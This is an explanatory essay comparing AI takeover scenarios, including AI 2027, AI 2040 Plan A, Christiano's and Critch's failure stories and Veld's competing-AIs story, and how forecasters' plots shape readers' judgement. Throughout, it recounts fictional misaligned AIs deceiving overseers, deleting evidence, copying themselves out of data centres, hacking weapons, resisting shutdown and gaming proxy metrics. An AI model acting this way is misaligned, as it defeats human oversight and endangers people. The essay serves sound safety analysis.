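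However, these chances come after Agent-5 has started work. It knows what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure none appears. When the committee votes in October, people are still judging Agent-4 with the help of an older AI that has just reported it. The vote is therefore the last major decision people make before the AI can largely control what they know.

After a vote to slow down, several other things have to go right:

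- Agent-4's discoveries turn out to be within human understanding, and its isolated copies fail to keep their stories consistent.
- The heads of five rival companies give up their most valuable projects without going to court.
- Researchers find a training method that produces the right goals within about three months, and AIs that people can't check keep those goals.
- No member of the committee seizes power while the rules are still being written.
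- China doesn't start a war, although it is already preparing to invade Taiwan.
- DeepCent-2 is misaligned in a way that makes it willing to bargain with Safer-4 and betray China.

The last of these probably affects who rules more than whether people survive. If the other five each had a 70% chance and were independent, all five would happen only about 17% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the vote could matter a great deal without making a good ending likely. If people survived 17% of the time after slowing down and 3% of the time after racing, slowing down would make survival nearly six times as likely, but still unlikely.

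The three months are the hardest part to believe, and Kokotajlo, the lead author, doubts them himself. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he said that getting a mind smarter than its makers to share their values would obviously take more than three months, and probably more than a year. Developers normally improve a product by watching it fail, but a clever misaligned AI could hide its failures until it was too late to fix them. He also expected that researchers would have to stop and start again several times on the way to superintelligence, and that some safety measures would slow training. If he is right, a real committee that voted to slow down for a few months would probably still reach the race ending, but a little later.

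### How realistic is the slowdown?

The AI Futures Project prefers slowing down to racing, but it didn't present the slowdown as a plan. It says it doesn't endorse many of the other choices in either branch and that the slowdown relies on optimistic technical assumptions. In its appendix, the project describes the ending as muddling through with "a combination of luck, rude awakenings, pivots", hard technical work and good people winning power struggles. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something similar.

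The team added a second ending partly to work out what success would look like, which turned out to be difficult. Lifland told AXRP that they spent some time trying to write a good ending that would work even if solving alignment took more than two or three months. They couldn't make one seem realistic, because a long pause needed international politics they found very hard to believe in. They published the version in which a short pause happens to be enough.

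*Thoughts on AI 2027* is much more pessimistic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, published it as one author's view. The author admires the scenario but considers the race ending the only realistic path, and says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". The author doesn't object to writing hopeful stories as long as readers know they are exercises in hope.

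One of the essayist's objections is that Agent-4 would know the committee might shut it down, partly because it would have read *AI 2027*. The essayist therefore expects it to copy itself out of the data centre and prepare to retaliate if it is shut down. It might also campaign for legal rights, and countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia might offer to host it in exchange for its help. In the slowdown branch it does none of this and mostly sticks to its assigned work.

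Agent-4's main reason for not escaping is that OpenBrain keeps giving it more power, but that reason is much weaker once a committee is considering switching it off. AI 2027 says in a footnote that Agent-4 could probably break into some of the servers it runs on. If it had used that ability to prepare, the point of no return might have come before October, and the committee could no longer have controlled it, however the vote went. Escaping wouldn't guarantee a takeover, but it is odd that an AI planning to control its successor has no plan for being switched off.

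Another objection is to how the researchers arrive at Safer-2. They avoid training the AIs to have nice-looking thoughts, which would teach them to hide bad ones, but MIRI's essayist points out that choosing whichever AI seems safe can have a similar effect. Suppose that one training method in 20 works, and that reading an AI's thoughts catches 95% of the failures. Out of 400 methods, 20 would work, and 19 of the 380 failures would go undetected. Reading the AIs' thoughts would therefore raise the chance of choosing a safe one from 5% to about 51%, which is a huge improvement but not enough to justify letting that AI oversee its successors.

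The essayist also thinks people cooperate too well in the scenario. If one country stopped, the other would overtake it, and if both stopped, some developers would continue elsewhere. Only a worldwide ban seems likely to work, and it would be extremely hard to achieve. The leaders of both countries are used to managing people, so they would probably ask for better supervision of the AI rather than a different kind of AI. This objection is harder to assess than the technical ones, but in both branches of the scenario the two governments fail to agree on a pause, and AIs negotiate both treaties.

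### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, another long scenario, with the kind of ending it had been unable to write before. In its announcement, *AI 2040*, the team calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the method as slowing research, making AI companies more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

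The plan starts with an agreement between the United States and China, described in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but isn't listed as an author. After several frightening incidents, an American president proposes joint regulation. China accepts because it shares many of the same worries and is losing the race, so it would benefit from an enforced tie. The countries don't have to trust each other, because they take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace about 98.5% of the existing ones through sales records and the enormous power use of large data centres, and move them to sites that both sides can inspect.

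In the improvised early stages, large-scale AI research stops completely for about six months in 2029, according to the LessWrong post *ai 2040 transparency plan*. A commentary on the EA Forum, *total research transparency would be nice*, describes a crude emergency deal that grows into a permanent system, with openness about research as its "beating heart". Companies would have to show one another and the public how they train their AIs. Safety researchers could then find mistakes more easily, and nobody could secretly train an AI to be loyal to one person, as some of OpenBrain's leaders are tempted to do.

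In the early 2030s both countries raise the permitted level of AI ability together. They stop in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. The AIs work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying an AI out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries watch them. People only have to assume that these AIs can't escape, not that they are aligned. The AIs then spend years on alignment research. Around 2040, when people are confident of the results, they give aligned AIs control over the most dangerous powers, such as nuclear weapons, and allow the development of superintelligence.

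If alignment isn't solved by then, the pause can continue, whereas in *AI 2027*'s slowdown OpenBrain has to build Safer-4 in April 2028 whether or not the safety team is ready. But Alexander gives several reasons not to wait fifty years. Chips and algorithms improve, so dangerous AIs become easier to train in secret. China or the United States might use the missing 1.5% of chips for a hidden project, which the team estimates would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. Agreements also break down. The Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years, although the main American–Russian arms treaties lasted decades. A deal with a 95% chance of surviving each year would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten years.

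Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that both sides should be able to destroy the data centres built during the deal if it collapsed. The world would by then have many more chips than when the deal began, so a new race would go even faster than the one the deal had stopped. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, rather than a single treaty that officials sign before going home. His model is the Second World War, when the Americans and Soviets coordinated constantly even though they spied on each other and distrusted each other.

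Plan A therefore depends much less on any one meeting than the slowdown ending does. A bad decision in 2032 could be corrected in 2033, because no AI would have become uncontrollable in the meantime. But the governments have to keep making reasonably good decisions for over a decade, and an American president has to start the process before an intelligence explosion begins. Alexander openly says that America makes only good choices because the authors decided it would, while other countries behave as they normally would.

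Critics concentrated on that assumption. Semafor's columnist thought the plan read "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders suddenly put humanity ahead of politics and greed. He also noted that the plan is supposed to bring enormous economic growth, and wondered whether that prospect might persuade people better than fear. Kokotajlo replied that the team was aiming for careful analysis, not persuasion. Supporters of faster AI development rejected the underlying claim that superintelligence would be so dangerous.

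A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement said Plan A seemed to assume that by 2028 American politicians will see AI and competition with China as a single problem, as AI safety researchers do. The reader doubted this, and asked why the government wouldn't simply take over the AI companies, which are unpopular and which it would hardly trust with something so dangerous. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown, the President goes some way toward this by merging the American projects. A nationalized project could still take part in a deal with China, but nationalization would make it harder to spread power widely, which is one of Plan A's main aims.

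Rodriguez and Cox report that the team gives something like its Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt it. On these figures, the world has about a 4–17% chance of following the plan and avoiding catastrophe.

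## How do other researchers' takeover stories from these years arrange events?

The stories of Prometheus, Clippy and Agent-4 each centre on a single machine or team that outwits everyone else. In other researchers' accounts, a great many systems gain control without any plan, or rival AIs bargain over the result. In some of these accounts, it is hard to identify a decisive event.

### Two more stories about one AI

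The story closest to *AI 2027* is *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer. It starts in early 2025 with AIs that can operate a computer and covers about two years. A company uses loops of self-improvement to train a much more powerful successor, U3, which quickly automates the company's research. Some people worry about U3's goals and about reasoning they can't follow, but the company largely ignores their concerns because of commercial and international competition. U3 keeps pretending to cooperate, becomes superintelligent and secretly takes control of the company's computers.

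The outcome seems to depend mostly on what happens inside the company, before outsiders know there is anything to resist. The main human mistake is ignoring warnings. That is harder to remove from a story than a 6–4 vote, because if one manager had listened, the same competition would probably have pushed the others to carry on.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI are more explicit about which parts of their story they believe. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) tells of Sable, an AI that escapes from the company that built it and eventually wipes out humanity. They present the ending as predictable but not the route, just as someone watching an amateur play chess against a far stronger player can confidently predict who will win but not the moves.

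If they are right, hardly any event in the Sable story would pass the removal test, because a clever enough AI would find another way. The decision to build it is the one that matters. This protects the story from most objections to its details, but the details also can't do much to support the conclusion. A reader who doubts that an AI would be that much better than everyone else at getting what it wants has to look for the argument elsewhere in the book.

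### Losing control by measuring the wrong things

Christiano, who had doubted that one firm could outgrow the rest of the world, wrote in *What failure looks like* (2019) that the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise is probably not what failure will look like. His account has no named companies, characters or dates. It has two parts, which he called "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang".

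The whimper starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice is much harder by trial and error, because nobody can quickly check whether the help worked. Machine learning consists largely of trying a huge number of things and doing more of what works, so it makes people much better at persuading Bob without making them much better at advising him.

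People therefore give AIs measurable substitutes for what they want. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 600 of them. Better policing that prevents a tenth of the burglaries would cut reports to 540. A reporting form so tedious that a sixth of those victims give up would cut reports to 500 without preventing any burglaries. A system that can try both and aims only to reduce reports will choose the form.

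Christiano expected something similar to happen throughout society. Companies would profit by manipulating customers and regulators, and police forces would create a false sense of security. Rich investors who wanted to improve the world would be surrounded by advisers who only convinced them that they were succeeding. For a while, people would notice these problems and choose better measures. But the systems would eventually become too complicated for humans to correct without help, and the AIs that took over this work would also be pursuing measurable goals. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

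No single event in this account is decisive. Without the tedious form, the police system would find another way to reduce reports, and if the police gave up AI, the companies and advisers would carry on. People really get richer for some time, so even well-informed observers disagree about whether things are going badly. Christiano thought there might never be a "discrete point" at which everybody agreed that something had gone wrong.

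There may still be a point of no return. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the AIs to 100 billion employees to whom people have delegated their work. By then people have no other way to get the work done. The AIs do almost everything in the world, don't want the change undone, and are powerful enough to prevent anyone from undoing it. But this point comes somewhere in a long series of ordinary decisions to delegate work to AIs, and whoever makes the last reversible one has no reason to think it differs from the others.

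Several commenters on *What failure looks like* thought much of this was already happening. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether it was a prediction or a description of current events. Tobias Baumann pointed out that organizations have always chased what they can measure, and asked why AI would make this worse. Christiano replied that he was describing the particular methods in use, which are unusually good at pursuing measurable goals. Rohin Shah expected AI to improve human reasoning too, which would help people keep up. The story's resemblance to ordinary life makes it easier to believe than Clippy's week, but also makes it hard to say when a badly run society has become one that AIs have taken over.

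### A sudden end to a gradual process

Christiano's bang has a different cause. Training keeps whatever scores well. An AI that wants influence for its own sake will also score well if it understands its situation, because good scores get it deployed. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such AIs. Many different goals lead to seeking influence, which suggests that such AIs could be common. But training changes an AI gradually, so it might produce one that does roughly the right thing before scheming becomes sophisticated enough to work.

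Once AIs of this kind exist, they are hard to get rid of. Giving more power to the ones that seem nice rewards them for seeming nice. For years the AIs make themselves useful and look harmless. Now and then one misbehaves openly, for example when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. People deal with these small failures, perhaps so well that they never face a medium-sized one that would alarm them enough to act.

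At some point society depends on so many automated systems that it couldn't recover if many of them failed together. The AIs then have more to gain from seizing what they can than from continuing to behave. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off a few failures, which make the disturbance worse and cause more failures. The disaster is less decisive than it looks, because without it the AIs would only have to wait for the next one. The failure to reduce the dependence beforehand matters much more, although reducing it could have been very expensive.

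Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, wasn't convinced that the AIs would turn on people together. He thought the most influential AIs might police one another because they would have the most to lose from a catastrophe. The world's leaders could probably destroy the present order if they all launched coups on the same day, he argued, but this doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on AI risk, answered that Chinese military commanders had broken away and become warlords in the early twentieth century without much coordination, and that today's leaders don't do this because most of them have little to gain. Ngo thought that AIs as powerful as companies would struggle to cause a catastrophe that others opposed, but that AIs as powerful as countries could do so fairly easily.

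When Ngo later reread Christiano's post, he found the description of the failures too vague to show what the AIs would be doing. He couldn't tell whether they would need to control armies or power stations, or how well they would have to cooperate, and he lowered his confidence in the scenario. Christiano's account applies to a wide range of futures because it leaves out such details, but without them a reader can't tell which failures people could recover from.

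Christiano's account has something in common with the stories about one AI. He wrote that if AI improved fast enough, he would expect something closer to the stereotype, with the same basic problems occurring inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. *AI 2027* describes roughly this happening inside OpenBrain.

### Companies that no longer need people

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) has more of a plot. Critch, also an AI safety researcher, wanted to describe how humanity could die out without any one person or machine causing it. In the main story, several technology companies sell software that recommends business decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all their work, and companies that don't use it begin to lose to companies that do.

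Largely automated businesses in mining, property, construction and utilities start trading with one another. Together with factories that can make almost anything, they form a "production web" that could keep running without the rest of the economy. Within a few years they replace all their human workers, who receive generous payments. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records that would have shown what they were doing.

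By this time even the companies' boards can't tell whether the machines are serving people or merely keeping them happy. The courts can't help, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting wonderful products at very low prices. By the time everyone understands that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need.

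Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and prosper, so the stricter countries either relax their rules or become unimportant.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to continue when disturbed and doesn't depend on who carries out which step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but they all arrive. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else may be easier than persuading one person to stay away.

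Critch's different versions in effect test his own story by removing parts of it. They are good evidence that he thinks the competitive pressure to produce more is what matters. They are weaker evidence that this pressure would win, because he wrote all of them and it wins every time. A version in which the largest economies agreed on rules for automated companies would be a harder test. The version with banks suggests that such an agreement would have to cover nearly every country where the companies could operate. Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another, as well as making individual AIs safer.

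Critics asked why a company's AI would stop serving its owners. An aligned AI could compete just as hard and use a small part of the proceeds to keep people alive and well. The cost would be modest. Suppose that most companies reinvest 99% of their income and one reinvests only 95%, with growth proportional to reinvestment. While the others grow 10,000-fold, this one grows 10,000^(95/99) ≈ 6,900-fold. It survives, about 31% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

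Critch answered that boards would check their AIs less and less often, because every check slows the company down. Each board would prefer everyone to slow down, but none could risk doing it alone. The critics replied that an AI that drifts away from its owners' wishes whenever they stop checking is simply misaligned. They seem to be right that the story needs misaligned AIs, since Critch writes that the companies' real objectives are huge, opaque networks of numbers left over from early training. But competition still explains why people would go on using such machines after they had begun to worry, which misalignment doesn't.

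Critch also wrote a much faster version, in which the traders are decentralized autonomous organizations, programs that make deals and hold money on their own. A company releases software for them on the first day to promote its new currency. By the 150th day, the organizations have arrangements with almost every major company. They give away houses and food, publish news that makes them look good and, early in the second year, persuade the nuclear powers to disarm. The organizations then start building factories that build factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until it runs out of resources. Without that limit, their number would multiply by six every day, and one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. Critch allows months for this stage, so a shortage of materials must slow the factories greatly.

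His "flash wars" are shorter still. Two rival countries build AIs that watch for an attack, and each threatens to annihilate the other in response. One system malfunctions and everyone dies, so nobody takes over the world. The outcome is the same whether the machines retaliate automatically or tell human officers to do it. The malfunction decides what happens that day, but even without that malfunction, countries that kept such systems running for decades would probably have another.

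### The last stage

In Gwern's story and the race ending of *AI 2027*, machines eventually kill the people who might have resisted. Christiano says much less about force. Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, objected in the comments on *What failure looks like* that the wording misled readers into imagining a takeover without robot armies. An article in Vox had described Christiano's whimper as a future of human irrelevance, with no precise prediction of extinction. Shulman pointed out that if AIs pursue goals of their own and every effective army is robotic, the AIs control the means of force, and people couldn't win even if they united.

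Christiano agreed that the article had misunderstood him, and said he had meant "influence" to include control of the military. But he expected things to go wrong before robots could defeat a united humanity, since humanity could lose more easily in other ways than in a straightforward war. He also worried that talking about armies would make unity look like a solution, when it would only buy time. Shulman accepted that AIs might act earlier but thought readers should still know where the process ends. Christiano then conceded that he had been unclear about the end state, and that a phrase like "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He stood by another of his images, in which military leaders issue an order and nobody carries it out.

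They disagreed more about the whimper. Christiano didn't expect AIs in that part of the account to start killing people soon. He thought even a crude goal, such as doing things that look acceptable to people watching on video, should rule out obvious murder. Shulman reminded him that he had once described how an AI with that goal might tamper with the camera instead. Christiano replied that weaker AIs could probably spot the early signs of tampering, so people would avoid the most blatant failures for quite a while. He admitted that the whole period might look short to an onlooker, with robots taking over perhaps a year after people lost the ability to steer events. He had focused on the earlier period because people could still have changed the outcome then.

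Shulman thought a long whimper was unlikely for another reason. People who had fairly well-aligned AIs would use them to build better ones and undo most of the damage. If people could no longer do this, they would soon lose nearly everything. He could also imagine a patchwork, an ending that none of the three main stories has. AIs would take over the United States and China, Japan would keep control of its own AIs and robot army, and both kinds of state would survive.

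Shulman's objection seems correct. If people could still switch the machines off by force, they would not have lost control for good. But the last stage doesn't have to be a battle. The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggested in the same discussion that AIs could win mainly by persuasion, and that killing people might be an afterthought. The race ending of *AI 2027* is much like this.

Critch's stories mention the last stage only in passing. The companies' buildings are "well-defended". In the version with banks, governments can't shut the companies down without a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them. In the fastest version, armed drones visit some of the leaders who are deciding whether to give up their nuclear weapons. Critch doesn't explain who first allowed private companies to have such defences. Allowing them could be a decisive moment, and one that would be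 easier for a government to prevent than competition in general.

### Ten endings instead of one

*Advanced AI possible futures* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, July 2025) presents five scenarios, each with a shared beginning and two endings. The Centre for Future Generations, the European think tank that published it, tried to avoid relying on a single plot. The scenarios differ in whether AI research speeds itself up or reaches a plateau, and in whether one dominant developer or several competing ones build the most advanced systems. The think tank also asked outside experts for feedback and talked informally with other groups writing scenarios, including the AI 2027 team.

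Three of the scenarios show how differently a story can branch:

| Scenario | What separates the endings | More hopeful ending | Darker ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Plateau | Whether one enormous training run produces a reliable AI agent | Progress slows and AI becomes an ordinary, widely available tool | Hackers remove the safeguards from a freely available model and attack poorly protected systems |
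| Big AI | How three dominant American companies use their position | AI agents do about 40% of American cognitive work, and unemployment rises | The companies threaten to withdraw their services from places that regulate them |
| Diplomacy | Whether safety research keeps up with AI's abilities | A treaty allows licensed companies to build powerful AIs under inspection | Trust between countries breaks down and safety becomes part of their rivalry |

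In *AI 2027*, a committee's decision determines which of the two endings happens. In the Plateau and Diplomacy scenarios, the endings depend largely on how research turns out. A successful training run leads to the worse ending in the Plateau scenario, because a rival soon matches it and releases its own model for anyone to download.

None of these six endings is an AI takeover. "Silicon Blackmail", the darker ending of Big AI, comes closest to a takeover by people. The European Union tries to strengthen its data protection rules, and the companies warn that they may leave. European businesses can't do without their services, so the EU gives in. Several American states then face the same threat, and each is afraid to act alone. Elections continue and civil liberties remain mostly intact, but politicians avoid laws the companies would dislike. If the EU had held out, the companies might have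 been less bold with the states, but nobody could have done without their product, so another threat might still have worked.

The Diplomacy scenario also includes an escape, but it ends very differently from Clippy's. A company called FrontierAI uses its AI, Nova, to improve its cybersecurity, and one copy builds hidden entrances into the system. That copy shuts down before using them. Months later, the company is running Nova for millions of people, partly on other firms' less secure computers. When a user keeps demanding quick profits from cryptocurrency, Nova finds one of the entrances, copies itself to rented machines abroad and starts running scams. It has made about $140,000 when researchers at a nonprofit recognize its writing style. FrontierAI, the American military's cyber command and several cloud companies then shut it down.

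The user hardly matters, because among millions of customers somebody else would have asked for the same thing, but the escape changes how politicians act. They had paid little attention when a more cautious company published research showing that one of its models nearly escaped by copying itself. After Nova, they hold a summit, fund safety research and set up a hotline between the American and Chinese leaders. However, Özcan and colleagues list a crisis that brings countries together among the scenario's starting assumptions, so the plot illustrates what a useful warning might look like but isn't evidence that a real one would have this effect.

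In February 2029 the cautious company, EthosAI, asks governments to halt development of AIs above a certain level, including those used only inside companies. Its monitoring catches 95% of attempts to get around the safeguards, but a single success could help terrorists make a biological weapon. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, 20 attempts would give about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). The two leaders agree only to restrict public releases, which is easier to verify, and let development continue in private. In the darker ending, this compromise makes things worse because outside researchers can no longer study the models they are trying to make safe.

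Having many endings lets the think tank include undramatic futures, such as one in which AI is moderately useful, but it leaves less room to explain the difficult parts. In the hopeful ending of Diplomacy, researchers develop a way to detect deception in October 2029 and announce a solution to scheming AIs six months later. This success is as convenient as the three months of successful research in *AI 2027*'s slowdown, and it gets only a few paragraphs.

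### Several AIs in one plot

Steven Veld, by contrast, put many competing actors into one continuous story. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, written around the start of 2026 with help from the AI 2027 team, makes two main changes to AI 2027. OpenBrain's lead over two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, is only a month, and Agent-4 fights back when people threaten to shut it down. Veld kept the dates the same to make the effects of these changes easier to see. The comparison still doesn't isolate their effects, because he also made alignment slightly easier, the American government more competent and AIs better at manipulation.

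The close race makes the public better informed. NeuroMorph rushes its AI to market, and a hospital network uses it to update its medicine-dispensing software. The AI removes a safety check that rarely does anything, and four patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers discover that the AI knew about the risk and said nothing. The company raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%, and Elaris uses the resulting research to build a trustworthy AI called Elara-3.

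In September 2027 OpenBrain's staff begin to suspect Agent-4. It expects this and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. There it allies with Deep-1, China's leading AI, which is also misaligned. The American government then has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other. The results are unclear because Agent-4 has deleted the worst evidence against itself, but the President has it shut down anyway. China freezes its copies too. By then Agent-4 has hidden other copies on computers around the world, so the decision that would have saved people in *AI 2027* comes too late.

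Kokotajlo welcomed this change. In comments included in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, he admitted that the original slowdown ending was flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". He thought the politics in Veld's story moved a bit too fast and ended a bit too well, although similar things often happened in the team's tabletop exercises.

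In November, Agent-4 publishes its own model weights and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen accept. Some give it control of weapons, and it secretly hacks the weapons of others. On December 4, Iran attacks an Elaris data centre with drones. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, now called Deep-2, hope for a world war, but the United States follows Elara-3's advice and responds with restraint. The AIs then offer to leave Earth alone in return for shares of the rest of the universe, with 50% going to Deep-2 and 25% to Agent-4. The United States and its allies would get the remaining 25%.

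These terms are very generous to the weaker side. The two AIs put their chance of taking over at just 10%, so if they cared only about their average share, a guaranteed 75% would be more than seven times as good as fighting. The Americans would give up perhaps a 90% chance of getting everything. Veld acknowledges that the AIs ask for more than is "fair", and explains that Elara-3 wants to avoid both mass death and any risk of losing everything. This caution is reasonable if a quarter of the universe is nearly as good for people as all of it. But it also means an AI willing to risk destruction can win large concessions from opponents who want to avoid it.

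Only the highest levels of the American government know about the division of space. Everyone else sees an arms control treaty, which at first requires the world to switch off about 90% of its AI computing power. The AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce both agreements. Later, the Chinese government falls and an American-led world government takes over. Because most of humanity never agrees to any of this, the story contains two takeovers. The United States gains control of Earth, and two misaligned AIs gain control of most of space.

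Many events could have changed this outcome, including the theft, the drone attack and the American response. The most important is probably the success of Elara-3's training. Without an aligned AI, people would have no ally that could keep up with Agent-4 and no representative they could trust in the negotiations. Having several companies makes it more likely that at least one will succeed in aligning its AI. But Veld says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project team, and that this is partly why Elaris succeeds in the story.

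One reader complained that the story leaves out when AIs stop depending on companies for resources and start controlling those resources directly. Another answered that this would happen once enough military power was loyal to an AI to stop anyone from taking the resources back. This closely resembles Shulman's objection to Christiano. The scenario includes drones, hackers and a division of the universe, but not the day when the AIs could first have defended what they had.

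Adding rivals changed the middle of *AI 2027* much more than the end. Veld tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many countries, but ran into problems with both. He was surprised that his ending was so similar to the original slowdown, and couldn't tell whether this reflected reality or a lack of imagination. He thought the deal could plausibly have collapsed into a world war, but wrote the version in which it holds, largely because that was easier to model.

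## Why do forecasters write a single line of events, and how does that affect readers' judgement?

Veld's doubt about his own ending applies to any story in which one machine, one company or one vote settles the future. The author may believe that a single factor would decide the outcome, or may have chosen a narrow plot because it is easier to write and to follow.

### Belief and craft

The belief that one company will pull ahead comes from the speed of the takeoff. When critics said that *AI 2027* should have had several companies racing closely, AI Futures Project replied that most industries have a leader, even if only by a few months, and that in an intelligence explosion a small lead in time becomes a large gap in ability. In the story, DeepCent's two-month lag grows into such a gap.

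On AXRP, Lifland said a fast takeoff could have a "lock-in moment", when a company, a government or a few of them together could take over the world if they wanted to. Many AIs might exist later, he said, but their actions would depend on what the people in control at that moment had chosen. On this view, a story centred on one committee is fairly realistic about who holds power.

Lifland called the idea oversimplified, and he doesn't take a fast takeoff for granted. His median estimate for the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence is two years, but he gives about a one-in-five chance that it takes ten years or more. He finds slower takeoffs harder to analyze in some ways, and less pressing because people could deal with them later. Those are sensible reasons to write about the fast case first, but they also mean that forecasters tend to pick the futures with the fewest decisions,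 as Tegmark did when he concentrated on the most rapid scenarios.

Other features of *AI 2027* came from the way it was written. The team finished its forecast of computing power early and copied the numbers into the story, where they were easy to adjust. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how soon superintelligence would follow, came later. They influenced the spacing of the milestones, but according to Lifland they mostly explained the team's reasoning after the fact. Moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029, or making it twice as fast or slow, would have meant rewriting much of the scenario, so the team made few such changes.

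*AI 2027* kept the year in its title after its lead author, Kokotajlo, had moved his forecast. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) traces his median date for AGI, by which the team means AI that beats top human experts at practically every mental task. His median was 2027 in January 2025 and moved to 2028 in February, mainly because of a model that Lifland had helped develop. The scenario came out in April. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change".

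Alexander spent far less time on the project than the other writers, but he rewrote several drafts, including the last one. Lifland thinks this probably contributed a great deal to the project's success. Lifland also said that the team chose to write a story partly because a story feels more real than an abstract argument and people are more likely to finish it.

One rough way to tell whether a plot feature reflects the author's beliefs or a storytelling choice is to ask whether the author would defend it outside the story. Lifland defends the lock-in moment, with reservations, but not the single leading company, which the team kept even after the race had started to look closer.

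### What detail costs

A detailed story comes true only if all of its steps happen. Suppose a plot has ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, even though a reader who checked each step would find it likely.

The ending may be much more likely than the plot, because other events could also lead to it. Suppose the full plot has a probability of 0.107. If half of the futures in which some step fails still end the same way, the chance of the ending is 0.107 + 0.893 × 0.5 ≈ 55%. If only a tenth of them do, it is about 20%. In both cases, readers mostly need to know about futures that the author didn't write down. Lifland's remark that the takeover in the race ending is overdetermined is a claim about those futures. He said that the team tried to choose the most likely answers to the big questions, such as the date, misalignment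 and the government's involvement, and then had to fill in details it knew were unlikely.

People often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) calls this mistake the conjunction fallacy and describes experiments on it. In the best known, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had campaigned for social justice. They then chose which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

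Experts made similar errors. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The estimate for both was more than three times as high, although two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone.

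A second pair of questions showed a smaller effect in the same direction. The forecasters put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Among 245 students, the estimated probability of a North American flood that drowned over 1,000 people was 2.2%, rising to 3.1% when the flood was described as caused by an earthquake in California.

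The errors seem to depend partly on one event explaining another. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about a man chosen at random from a health survey, 58% of students thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question combined his heart attack with the age of an unrelated man, only 29% made the mistake. Takeover stories often link events causally. In one, China steals the AI, so OpenBrain can't risk pausing, so the committee votes to continue. Each cause makes the next event feel more natural, even though every added event makes the complete story less probable.

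In the Istanbul experiment, each forecaster saw only one version of the question. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote the story about Sable, pointed out that with this design the first group can't have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", since nobody had mentioned an invasion to them. A possible weakness is that the second group's question may have suggested a route to a diplomatic crisis that the first group had overlooked, in which case the higher estimate might be reasonable and the lower one too low. That can't explain the Linda result, where the same people saw both statements.

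Both effects probably influence readers of takeover stories. Someone who had never considered that an AI might sabotage the research meant to control it has learned something from *AI 2027*, and may reasonably become more worried. That reader should still think a takeover by some route is more likely than a takeover by the route in the story. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. Scenarios favour outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that could come about in many unlikely ways. A successful plan makes a better plot than a failed one, because a plan can fail through many different small mishaps, none of which looks likely enough to write about.

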